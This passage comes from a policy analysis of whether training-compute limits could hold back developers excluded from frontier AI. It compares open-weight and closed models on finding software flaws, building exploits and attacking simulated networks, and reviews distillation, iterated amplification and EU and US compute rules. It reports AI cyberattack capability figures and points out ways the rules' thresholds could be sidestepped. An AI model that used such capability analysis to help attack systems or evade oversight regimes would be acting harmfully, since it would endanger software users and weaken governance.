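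When given the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of 80 runs, and they never described the flaw completely. When given only the function, the closed models identified the general nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time, and Qwen did so in seven of eight runs. On the OpenBSD flaw, Qwen did about as well as Opus, while Gemini failed in all eight runs. A whole file is still a tiny part of an operating system, so even the harder version of this test left out most of the search.

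Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a more elaborate procedure. Vidoc, which also sells a product for finding flaws, ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-source scaffold OpenCode. The model divided the file into sections, and a separate agent examined each section and could read the rest of the project. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in the cryptography library Botan in all three runs per case. Opus also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither fully identified the flaws in two other programs, FFmpeg and wolfSSL. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

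Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs and found it in all three of Vidoc's. Vidoc divided the file, which probably explains much of the difference and supports Fort's emphasis on the system, although the two companies also used different prompts and standards for a correct answer. But GPT-5.4 failed three times with Vidoc's procedure, so the choice of model still mattered. Vidoc's results also concern closed models, which an excluded developer can't download, though they help to show how far Mythos was ahead of other commercial models.

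Fort followed his first study with a search that gave the model no hints. *System Over Model* describes the scanner, which sends every file in a project through the same steps. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file and looks for flaws, and then several rounds of review are meant to weed out false alarms. The reviewing model can search the project's text but can't run the code.

Fort first tried six models on the whole file with the FreeBSD flaw, three times each. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. The open model gpt-oss-120b was right in all six of its runs. These results are far better than the same models' results without the extra steps, but Fort did not count false alarms about the rest of the file.

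He then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model of that generation. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 most promising with coding assistants and reported several as real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one, and the project's security team was investigating another that had apparently been there for 26 years. Model use for all of this, including the tests on other models, cost less than $100. GPT-5.4-nano is a closed model, but both gpt-oss models also found the 26-year-old bug in every run when given the right file. Fort expects the scanner to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's full system has found.

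The best evidence on how open models perform across many files comes from a blog post by the security researcher clearbluejar, *System Over Model, Tested*. clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B, and neither model's final list included the showcase flaw. In repeat tests, Gemma recognised the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file containing it, and gpt-oss-20b's review kept it in 11 of 14 tries. A developer could fix most such misses by running the scan more than once.

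False alarms were a bigger problem. Only one of Gemma's 30 findings was a real defect, and gpt-oss-20b's 21 were also mostly false alarms. At those rates, a scan of the whole kernel would leave 15,000 to 21,000 findings for someone to check. Fort's scan left only hundreds, so the rate must depend heavily on the model, the settings or the part of the code. Having the same model check whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw cut the lists to 5 and 4 findings. Gemma's original list didn't contain the showcase flaw, so the researcher added it separately, and the check kept it in all five runs. He designed the check after seeing these false alarms, and nobody has shown that it works as well on other software.

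Open models may already match Mythos on some kinds of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports that an open-weight model beat Mythos on one class of access-control flaws. The open model found more of the known flaws, a larger share of its reports were correct, and a run cost $4.29. Semgrep cautions that a model graded Mythos's answers while fixed rules graded the others, and that it tested Mythos in a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once.

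In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found it unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, so spending may explain much of the surge in reported flaws that followed. In curl, an unusually well-audited program whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in discovery is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

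### Completing a whole operation

To use a flaw, an attacker has to turn it into a working attack, called an exploit, and usually combine it with other steps to reach their target. None of the outsiders tried this. Fort asked his models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible answers, but he didn't let them build or run anything. He accepts that this part of the work may depend more on frontier models.

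Mythos had its clearest lead in exploit development. In an experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, which produced a working exploit 181 times. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and placed Mythos about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

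Skill with exploits also helps rule out false alarms, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Mythos could therefore partly verify its own findings, but Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security-testing company XBOW found it less impressive at confirming exploits than at auditing code. Security vendors consistently got the best results from such models when experienced researchers guided them and checked their findings.

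In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open and closed models more systematically. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One test had 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The other was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where the agent had to complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on this network.

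| Test | Open model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, but DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the network doesn't quite fit that range, because Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for security work even then. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The records don't show whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of a long task.

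The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' listed prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would cover 71 DeepSeek runs, but the extra runs would help only if some got past the point where the others stalled.

Larger token budgets improve results. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its short tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. The newest models improved further with budgets above 100 million. On the simulated networks, AISI reports that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do.

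A higher token limit did not help the open models catch up, however. AISI repeated its comparison on a larger set of short tasks with 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the original limit, and each open model still matched the same closed models as before. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

The closed models in these comparisons all predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which produced some of the largest jumps AISI has measured. AISI warns that the lag can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. The lag also reflects the fact that Z.ai and DeepSeek kept up by training new models, which an excluded developer might not be allowed to do.

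### Writing detections for defenders

Open models came closer to the frontier on a defensive task. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open and 7 closed models on CTI-REALM, a benchmark from other researchers. In each task, the agent reads about an attack campaign, works out which system logs would have recorded it, and writes a query that detects it. The published version stops an agent after 70 messages and gives no credit for an unfinished task. Garg and colleagues raised the limit to 300, and every model then finished.

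The last column of the table gives a new score that they obtained by running each submitted query on the logs.

| Model | Weights | Overall score | Cost of 50 tasks | Score of the detection query when run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | Open | 0.74 | $2 | 0.70 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.72 | $32 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 0.71 | $28 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.69 | $50 | 0.71 |
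| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.68 | At least $9 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | 0.65 | $24 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 0.34 | $3 | 0.40 |

Two open models lead on the overall score, but the differences at the top are too small to establish an order. GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70 in another run, which would have placed it third. The test did not include Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, so although open models matched some strong closed models, the results do not show that they reached the frontier.

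The overall score also gives credit for the wrong things. The benchmark grades the results the agent pastes into its answer, without ever running the detection query. For an earlier stage, it gives full marks if any two queries returned data. Garg and colleagues checked whether the agent had tested the query it submitted, and made similar changes to other stages. The table gives the median scores for both groups of models.

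| Stage | Original score, open | Original score, closed | New score, open | New score, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the attack techniques | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Querying the logs | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Detection query | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The open models fell behind on the first two stages, where they had led, and further behind on the detection query. These medians exaggerate the gap between the best models, because the open group includes several small or old ones. On every new score, the best open and best closed models were within 0.04 of each other.

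Of the eight models AISLE tested, gpt-oss-120b was the best at recognising flaws and the only one that reliably judged the repaired code safe, yet it came second to last of 26 here. Success on a short test, such as spotting a problem on one page of code, is evidently a poor guide to how well a model handles a job with many steps.

### Reaching a dangerous level without matching the frontier

Very small open models can already recognise some serious flaws in a short piece of code. One of them is gpt-oss-20b, whose estimated training compute is below even MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so no threshold now under discussion would have prevented its training. The same models can help find new flaws in large projects if someone skilled sorts through the false alarms. For this kind of work, the danger may depend more on the user's expertise than on the model.

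No open model completed a whole attack on a realistic network in any of these tests. AISI judged from Mythos Preview's success on one simulated network that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems without human help, though even that network had no active defenders. GLM-5.2 is roughly level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks, and Opus 4.6 almost never produced a working exploit in Anthropic's Firefox test. If frontier training had stopped in mid-2026, the available open models would probably have been worse than Mythos at developing exploits.

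With more inference, open models might not have stayed behind Mythos. An exploit either works or fails, so a developer could make thousands of attempts and keep whatever succeeds. Extra inference has its best record on tasks like this. No published test has tried this with a strong open model on the tasks where Mythos pulled ahead. If open developers were free to keep training, a lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open model at Mythos's April level between August and November 2026, but AISI warns against this kind of prediction.

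Doing harm also takes more skill as defenders repair their software. Epoch AI found that serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. An outsider who reaches Mythos's April level a year late will find fewer easy targets in the software that Glasswing's members maintain. Other software may not improve as quickly. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* predicts that Mythos will be least useful on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software, because these differ from most of the code it was trained on.

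## How the gap to the frontier moves over time

The makers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro stayed within several months of the frontier by training new models. A developer barred from doing this can only give a finished model one-off boosts. How long each boost keeps that developer close to the frontier depends on how fast the leader improves and how much of the leader's progress reaches everyone else.

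### The access effect and the performance effect

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a developer who spends the same amount gets a better model. The same improvements cause both effects, so an advance that helps a small developer reach last year's level also helps a large one move past it.

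Their model has two steps:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Each dollar a developer invests buys more compute as chips get cheaper, and the same amount of compute produces a better model as researchers find better algorithms. If everyone has the same chips and algorithms, the developer that invests the most stays ahead and discovers each new capability first.

A compute threshold caps the number of operations a developer can use in a training run. Under that cap, cheaper chips lower the cost of the largest permitted run but no longer improve the resulting model. Better algorithms still improve it, because they get more performance out of the same number of operations. A developer whose base model is frozen can't use better algorithms to improve that model either, although cheaper chips still let the developer run more inference.

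Pilz and colleagues also describe where laggards can catch up completely. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost nothing left to gain there. Routine office work may have a similar ceiling. Where models compete directly, as in trading or litigation, even a small lead can be worth a lot. Leaders have also raised their spending faster than others and kept some of their algorithms secret, which widens the gap.

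### How far open models have trailed

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of three months and about 7 ECI points behind the frontier from January 2023 to October 2025. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and 8 points.

The two 2026 figures, four months and 8 points, seem inconsistent at first. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, it gains only about 5 points in four months and takes between six and seven months to gain 8.

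The difference comes mostly from a lenient definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. It tests this by recalculating the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and counts the open model as level with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months, which agrees much better with the gap in points. The 90% interval for that gap is 7 to 11 points, or roughly five and a half to nine and a half months of progress.

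The table shows some of the scores and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Closed | No estimate | 153.5 |
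| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | No estimate | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Closed | No estimate | 159.4 |

DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 by 7 points with less than a sixth of the training compute, a clear case of the access effect. But it came out 21 months after GPT-4, and the frontier had advanced by then. Kimi K2.6 scored between GPT-5, which was eight months older, and Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored nearly 8 points higher.

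The real gap may be longer than six months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed companies also don't always release their best models, and comparisons leave out models that outsiders can't test.

Later measurements vary with the subject and the method. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a cybersecurity lag similar to the upper end of AISI's range. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

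These figures show no sign of open models steadily closing the gap, or of a collapse. Even if the lag stays constant, a user who needs a fixed level of ability still gains a great deal as open models improve. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, whereas hardly anyone had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work.

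### What open models owe to large training runs and closed models

A developer barred from frontier training cannot assume it would lag by the same amount, because the companies behind these open models kept training. Epoch AI estimates that most of the strongest open models from mid-2025 to January 2026 were trained with between 3 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. All of these training runs used more compute than MIRI's limit allows and far less than Forethought's.

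Even with large runs, these companies had far less compute than their closed rivals. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year. At that rate, better algorithms would explain a factor of only about 1.7 over that time, leaving a factor of almost seven unexplained. GPT-5's compute figure is speculative, and Moonshot may have tuned K2.5 more closely for the benchmarks, so the true unexplained factor could be much smaller.

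Another possible explanation is that some open developers train on the outputs of closed models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference, and finds this method the most promising. Inventing better algorithms does not obviously favour companies with less compute, because testing new ideas takes a lot of it. Leaders can also copy the techniques that others publish, and if both sides use the same ones, the tenfold gap remains.

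Training on a stronger model's outputs mainly helps developers who are behind. A Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. Smaller models benefit less, and the version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. The Olmo 3 models beat the best open models of their size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, though outputs from other models were only one part of their training recipe. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI weakly guesses that the method reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold, across a broad range of tasks.

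A training limit alone would not stop this. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability. Training K2.5 on that many would take

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

which is a thirteenth of the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training K2.5 on all of those would take about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would need approval but stay within the draft's post-training limit.

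An excluded developer would lose this source without access to the stronger model. A joint project could serve only selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It could also hide the model's reasoning and show only final answers. Under MIRI's draft, no stronger models would appear, but existing ones could keep answering questions.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, American rules tightened Chinese developers' access to rented chips in 2026 while Anthropic strengthened its defences against copying. The article estimates that the developers' lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. It also cites a score of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

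The estimate of nine months rests on early reports, and other evidence from about the same time suggests a smaller gap. Raschka's figure for the same Kimi model is 93 days. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the gap narrowed, citing K3.1 Pro's win over GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. It also reports that Artificial Analysis had rebuilt its index so that companies couldn't train on most of the test, which may have hurt open models more. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

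### A frozen base model against a moving frontier

Suppose an excluded developer and a leader start with equally good models, and the excluded developer then stops training altogether. A new boost gives its model a compute-equivalent gain of 10, so the model performs as if it had been trained with ten times the compute. The leader has no such boost but keeps training larger models.

If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of r each year and the boost has a gain of G, the leader catches up after

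t = log G / log r years

Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. With r = 5, a tenfold gain lasts

log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.43 years

or about 17 months. If the leader's algorithms also improve threefold a year, r rises to 15 and the gain lasts only 0.85 years, or about 10 months. After another 10 months, the leader is ahead by a factor of ten.

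The example is illustrative. Epoch AI's table lists no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so nobody outside these companies can say how large the present gap is in FLOP. Ord thinks that pre-training compute has been growing more slowly since 2024. If compute grew threefold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, the tenfold gain would last almost 13 months.

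A real outsider would probably start behind the frontier. If the best open model is about six and a half months behind, as the 8-point gap suggests, a boost worth 10 months would put it ahead for less than four months. Even that lead assumes the leader does nothing to boost its own model.

### Changing the assumptions

The time depends much more on the leader's behaviour than on the size of the boost.

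| Assumption | Outsider's net gain | Yearly growth of the leader's advantage | Time until the leader catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader's compute grows | 10 | 5 times | 17 months |
| The leader's compute and algorithms both improve | 10 | 15 times | 10 months |
| The leader gets a fivefold gain from the same boost | 2 | 15 times | 3 months |
| The outsider combines three overlapping boosts | 39 | 15 times | 16 months |
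| The task allows cheap checking and many attempts | 1,000 | 15 times | 31 months |
| An agreement slows the frontier | 10 | 2 times | 40 months |

Leaders can usually use the boosts too. Imbue's scaffold, for example, helped strong models almost as much as weak ones. If a boost gives the outsider a tenfold gain and the leader a fivefold gain, the outsider gains only a factor of 2 on the leader. If both gain equally, the outsider doesn't catch up any sooner.

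Combining boosts helps less than one might expect. Suppose that an outsider has three with gains of 10, 5 and 3. Multiplied together they would give 150, but with the discount for overlap that Lifland and colleagues chose, the total is

10 × 5^0.6 × 3^0.36 ≈ 39

The two extra boosts add about six months to the original ten. Even with no overlap, the total would be about 22 months. Each further month requires multiplying the gain again, so an outsider would need a steady supply of new boosts to keep up.

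Villalobos and Atkinson thought inference could replace three or four orders of magnitude of training compute on tasks whose answers are easy to check. A 1,000-fold gain would last two and a half years against a leader who didn't use the method. A leader who cared about the same problem could also make thousands of attempts, so this figure is most relevant to problems the leader ignores.

If the rules allow new training below a threshold, the outsider doesn't have to keep the same base model. Suppose the outsider already trains at the maximum permitted scale and gets the leader's better algorithms immediately. Both sides then gain the same threefold improvement each year, and only the leader's growing compute widens the gap, so the tenfold boost again lasts 17 months. Under MIRI's limit, however, an outsider who trained a new model this way would at first get one worse than K2.5.

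Algorithms probably won't spread so completely. Leaders can keep them secret, and Epoch AI points out that some innovations, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute in larger training runs. A small developer that knew exactly how such a method works could still gain less from it. Frontier companies can also use their best models to speed up their research, so the leader may progress faster in the next few years.

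Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP would leave much more room. It is about 170 times K2.5's training compute, so a developer who started at K2.5's scale and increased its compute fivefold a year would take more than three years to reach it. Until then, money and chips would restrict the developer more than the law would. But Forethought also proposes that its consortium make training runs three to ten times larger, which could cancel most or all of a tenfold boost in one step.

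Outsiders' gains last longer if the frontier slows. If the leader's effective compute only doubled each year, a tenfold gain would last more than three years. If frontier training and research stopped, the gain would last indefinitely, although the companies that hold the strongest closed models could also improve those models in the same ways.

A boost can save more time when the goal is a fixed level of capability. Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and that algorithms anyone can use improve threefold a year. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would reach it after

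log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

With a tenfold boost, the same developer would need only a tenfold improvement in algorithms and would get there in 2.1 years. The boost therefore brings this date forward by about two years, whereas it gains ten months against a fast-moving leader. If an agreement also slowed research on algorithms, the boost would save even more time.

The wait could be much shorter when training is unrestricted. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Still, the report came only six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's success with known Firefox flaws.

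### Training on boosted outputs

So far each boost has left the weights alone. Ord's second argument is that a developer could turn a boost into a permanent improvement and then apply the boost again:

1. Use extra inference to get better answers than the model normally gives.
2. Train a model of the same size to produce answers of that quality without the extra inference.
3. Repeat with the improved model.

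Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. Unlike training on a closed model's outputs, it doesn't require a stronger teacher model, so a developer barred from frontier training could try it using only an open-weight model.

Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go from scratch. It began with a randomly initialised network that suggested moves and estimated each side's chance of winning. Searching ahead, with thousands of calls to the network, produced much better play than the network's first guess. The program played 25,000 games against itself this way, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games. The improved network made the next round of search stronger.

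Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord calculates as about 1,160 rounds. Its rating was then 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, which is professional strength but more than 2,000 points lower, so training had captured only part of what search could do.

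Go also has a perfect verifier, since the rules determine who won. A language model's boosted answers are useful for training only if they are better than its normal ones and the developer can tell which ones are right. Checking answers should be easiest for programs and formal proofs. Ord suggests that for essays a developer could use inference compute to edit and judge many drafts, but the judge's errors would then end up in the training data.

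Ord himself doubts that the loop will work broadly. It might level off after a few rounds, need a larger model each time, or take years of engineering. He wrote in October 2025 that laboratories had not yet been seen to use it successfully with language models, although reports suggested that OpenAI had trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, which would be at least one round of the loop.

Generating huge amounts of careful reasoning is expensive, so the loop becomes more practical as inference gets cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla's evidence that conditions favour the loop is circumstantial. He points to the trend towards smaller, overtrained models and the median 73-fold yearly fall in the cost of running Artificial Analysis's tests.

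The cost estimate is very uncertain. When the trends are weighted by their statistical precision, cost falls by a factor of about 32,000 a year, largely because one series begins with the expensive o1. Ruiloba Portilla also cites estimates for the price of tokens alone, including one from Epoch AI in which the median fall is a factor of 50 a year, with a range from 9 to 900.

Neither trend shows that anyone is running the loop, as he acknowledges. Companies have an obvious reason to train small models, since millions of customers use them. The falling cost is that of matching a score some model has already reached, whereas the loop needs answers better than the current model's own.

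The developer changes the weights at step 2, so from then on the loop is no longer an after-training boost. Under MIRI's draft, it then counts as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP. If each round trained K2.5 on 4 billion tokens, the limit would allow about 130 rounds, even if inspectors added up the compute from every round. The developer would need approval after the first 13.

Generating the data could take far more compute than training on it. If the developer made 100 attempts for each one worth keeping, a round would produce 400 billion tokens, which takes

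2 × (32 × 10^9) × (400 × 10^9) ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

or 33 times as much as the training. If the limit covered this compute as well, the developer could complete only three full rounds. A limit on post-training therefore restricts the loop much more tightly if it counts the practice attempts.

TTT-Discover already works like a small version of the loop, but it improves the model for only one problem. Ord's argument requires improvements that carry over to other problems and build on each other. No published experiment appears to have measured how much an open model can improve this way within 10^23 FLOP.

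## What rules count, and whether inference can be limited

The European Union already counts the practice attempts in a loop like Ord's, as well as the training, toward its compute threshold. It doesn't count scaffolds or the inference compute used to run a finished model, which are the easiest boosts for an excluded developer to get.

### The European rules

The AI Act doesn't ban large training runs or require a licence for them. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine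 a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission will base its enforcement on this one. (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year later, so either a newer edition exists or the date is a slip.)

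The European Commission (2025) asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities:

- Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count, along with pre-training.
- Generating training data counts unless the data are public. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count.
- When a developer merges models, the compute used to train all the merged weights counts.
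- Training a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one does not count. Nor does research that improves a model only through what people learn from it.

Suppose Moonshot itself ran Ord's loop on Kimi K2.5, made 100 attempts for each one it kept, and did not make the data public. Each round would add about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so the model's total would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 160 rounds. If only the training compute counted, this would take more than 5,000 rounds.

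Developers who modify someone else's model are much less restricted. They take on a provider's duties only if they change the model significantly, and the European Commission's rough test is whether they used more than a third of the original training compute. For K2.5, a third is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 19 times the post-training limit in MIRI's draft and enough to train the model on another 10 trillion tokens. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning therefore creates no such duties, and that developers who exceed a third need only document their own changes. Pistillo and Villalobos had earlier suggested that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute.

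Both figures are high, given how little compute some useful changes take. Toolformer learned to use tools with about 0.1% of its original training compute. The one-third test also applies to each developer separately. If one group added just under a third to K2.5's training compute and a second group did the same to the result, the total would slightly exceed 10^25 FLOP, but neither group would have failed the test.

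The training compute of a merged model is even harder to count. Two fine-tuned copies of K2.5 share nearly all their training. If the shared part counts once for each copy, the merged model's total is at least 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. If it counts only once, the total is little more than 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission doesn't specify which method to use. It is also unclear whether an outsider who averages the two copies, which takes almost no compute, becomes the provider of the merged model.

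Scaffolds and inference can still matter when the Commission judges a model's capabilities directly, which it may do for models below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission advises providers who contest a classification to describe the tools they expect their model to use. Ord says the EU's code of practice requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute.

However, the standard for this judgement rises over time. The Act concerns capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to change as models improve. If a boosted open model reached a dangerous capability a year after the frontier did, it might no longer rank among the most advanced. The duties also apply only to models on the EU market, so they wouldn't cover a developer elsewhere who boosts an open model for private use.

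### American laws and bills

American thresholds are ten times higher. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, imposes transparency requirements on firms based on their revenue and training compute, with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as Ord describes. A developer starting from K2.5 would have to add about 16 times the model's training compute to reach this threshold, even if every operation counted, so the law's treatment of fine-tuning and merging makes no practical difference to that developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also targets frontier model developers.

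Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and his successor revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards that threshold. The order did not address inference or the reuse of existing models.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, is the only one of these measures that dealt with scaffolds. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. It also defined "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, lightly fine-tuned copies, copies with other changes made after training, and copies combined with other software. This last category would have included a covered model in a scaffold, even without further training. But the definition applied only to copies of covered models, so K2.5 in a scaffold would have stayed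 outside the bill however capable the combination was.

A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have reached further, covering any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This would have kept the capability standard fixed as algorithms improved, but legislators replaced it. In his veto message, the governor questioned whether the law should depend on the cost and number of computations at all, rather than on a model's actual risks.

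The table compares these rules with MIRI's draft agreement.

| Rule | Fine-tuning | Merging | Scaffolding | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Counted, but outsiders take on duties only above a third of the original compute | Counted, but unclear for shared training and for outsiders | Not counted | Not counted, except to generate private training data |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Unclear | Unclear | Not counted | Not counted |
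| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Counted if the original model was covered | Probably a derivative if one of the merged models was covered | A derivative if the model was covered | Not counted |
| MIRI's draft (proposed) | Counted, with a separate limit | Plain averaging seems not to count, and a search over many mixtures is unclear | Not counted | Not counted, though generating practice attempts for training is unclear |

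### Proposals to allow for boosts

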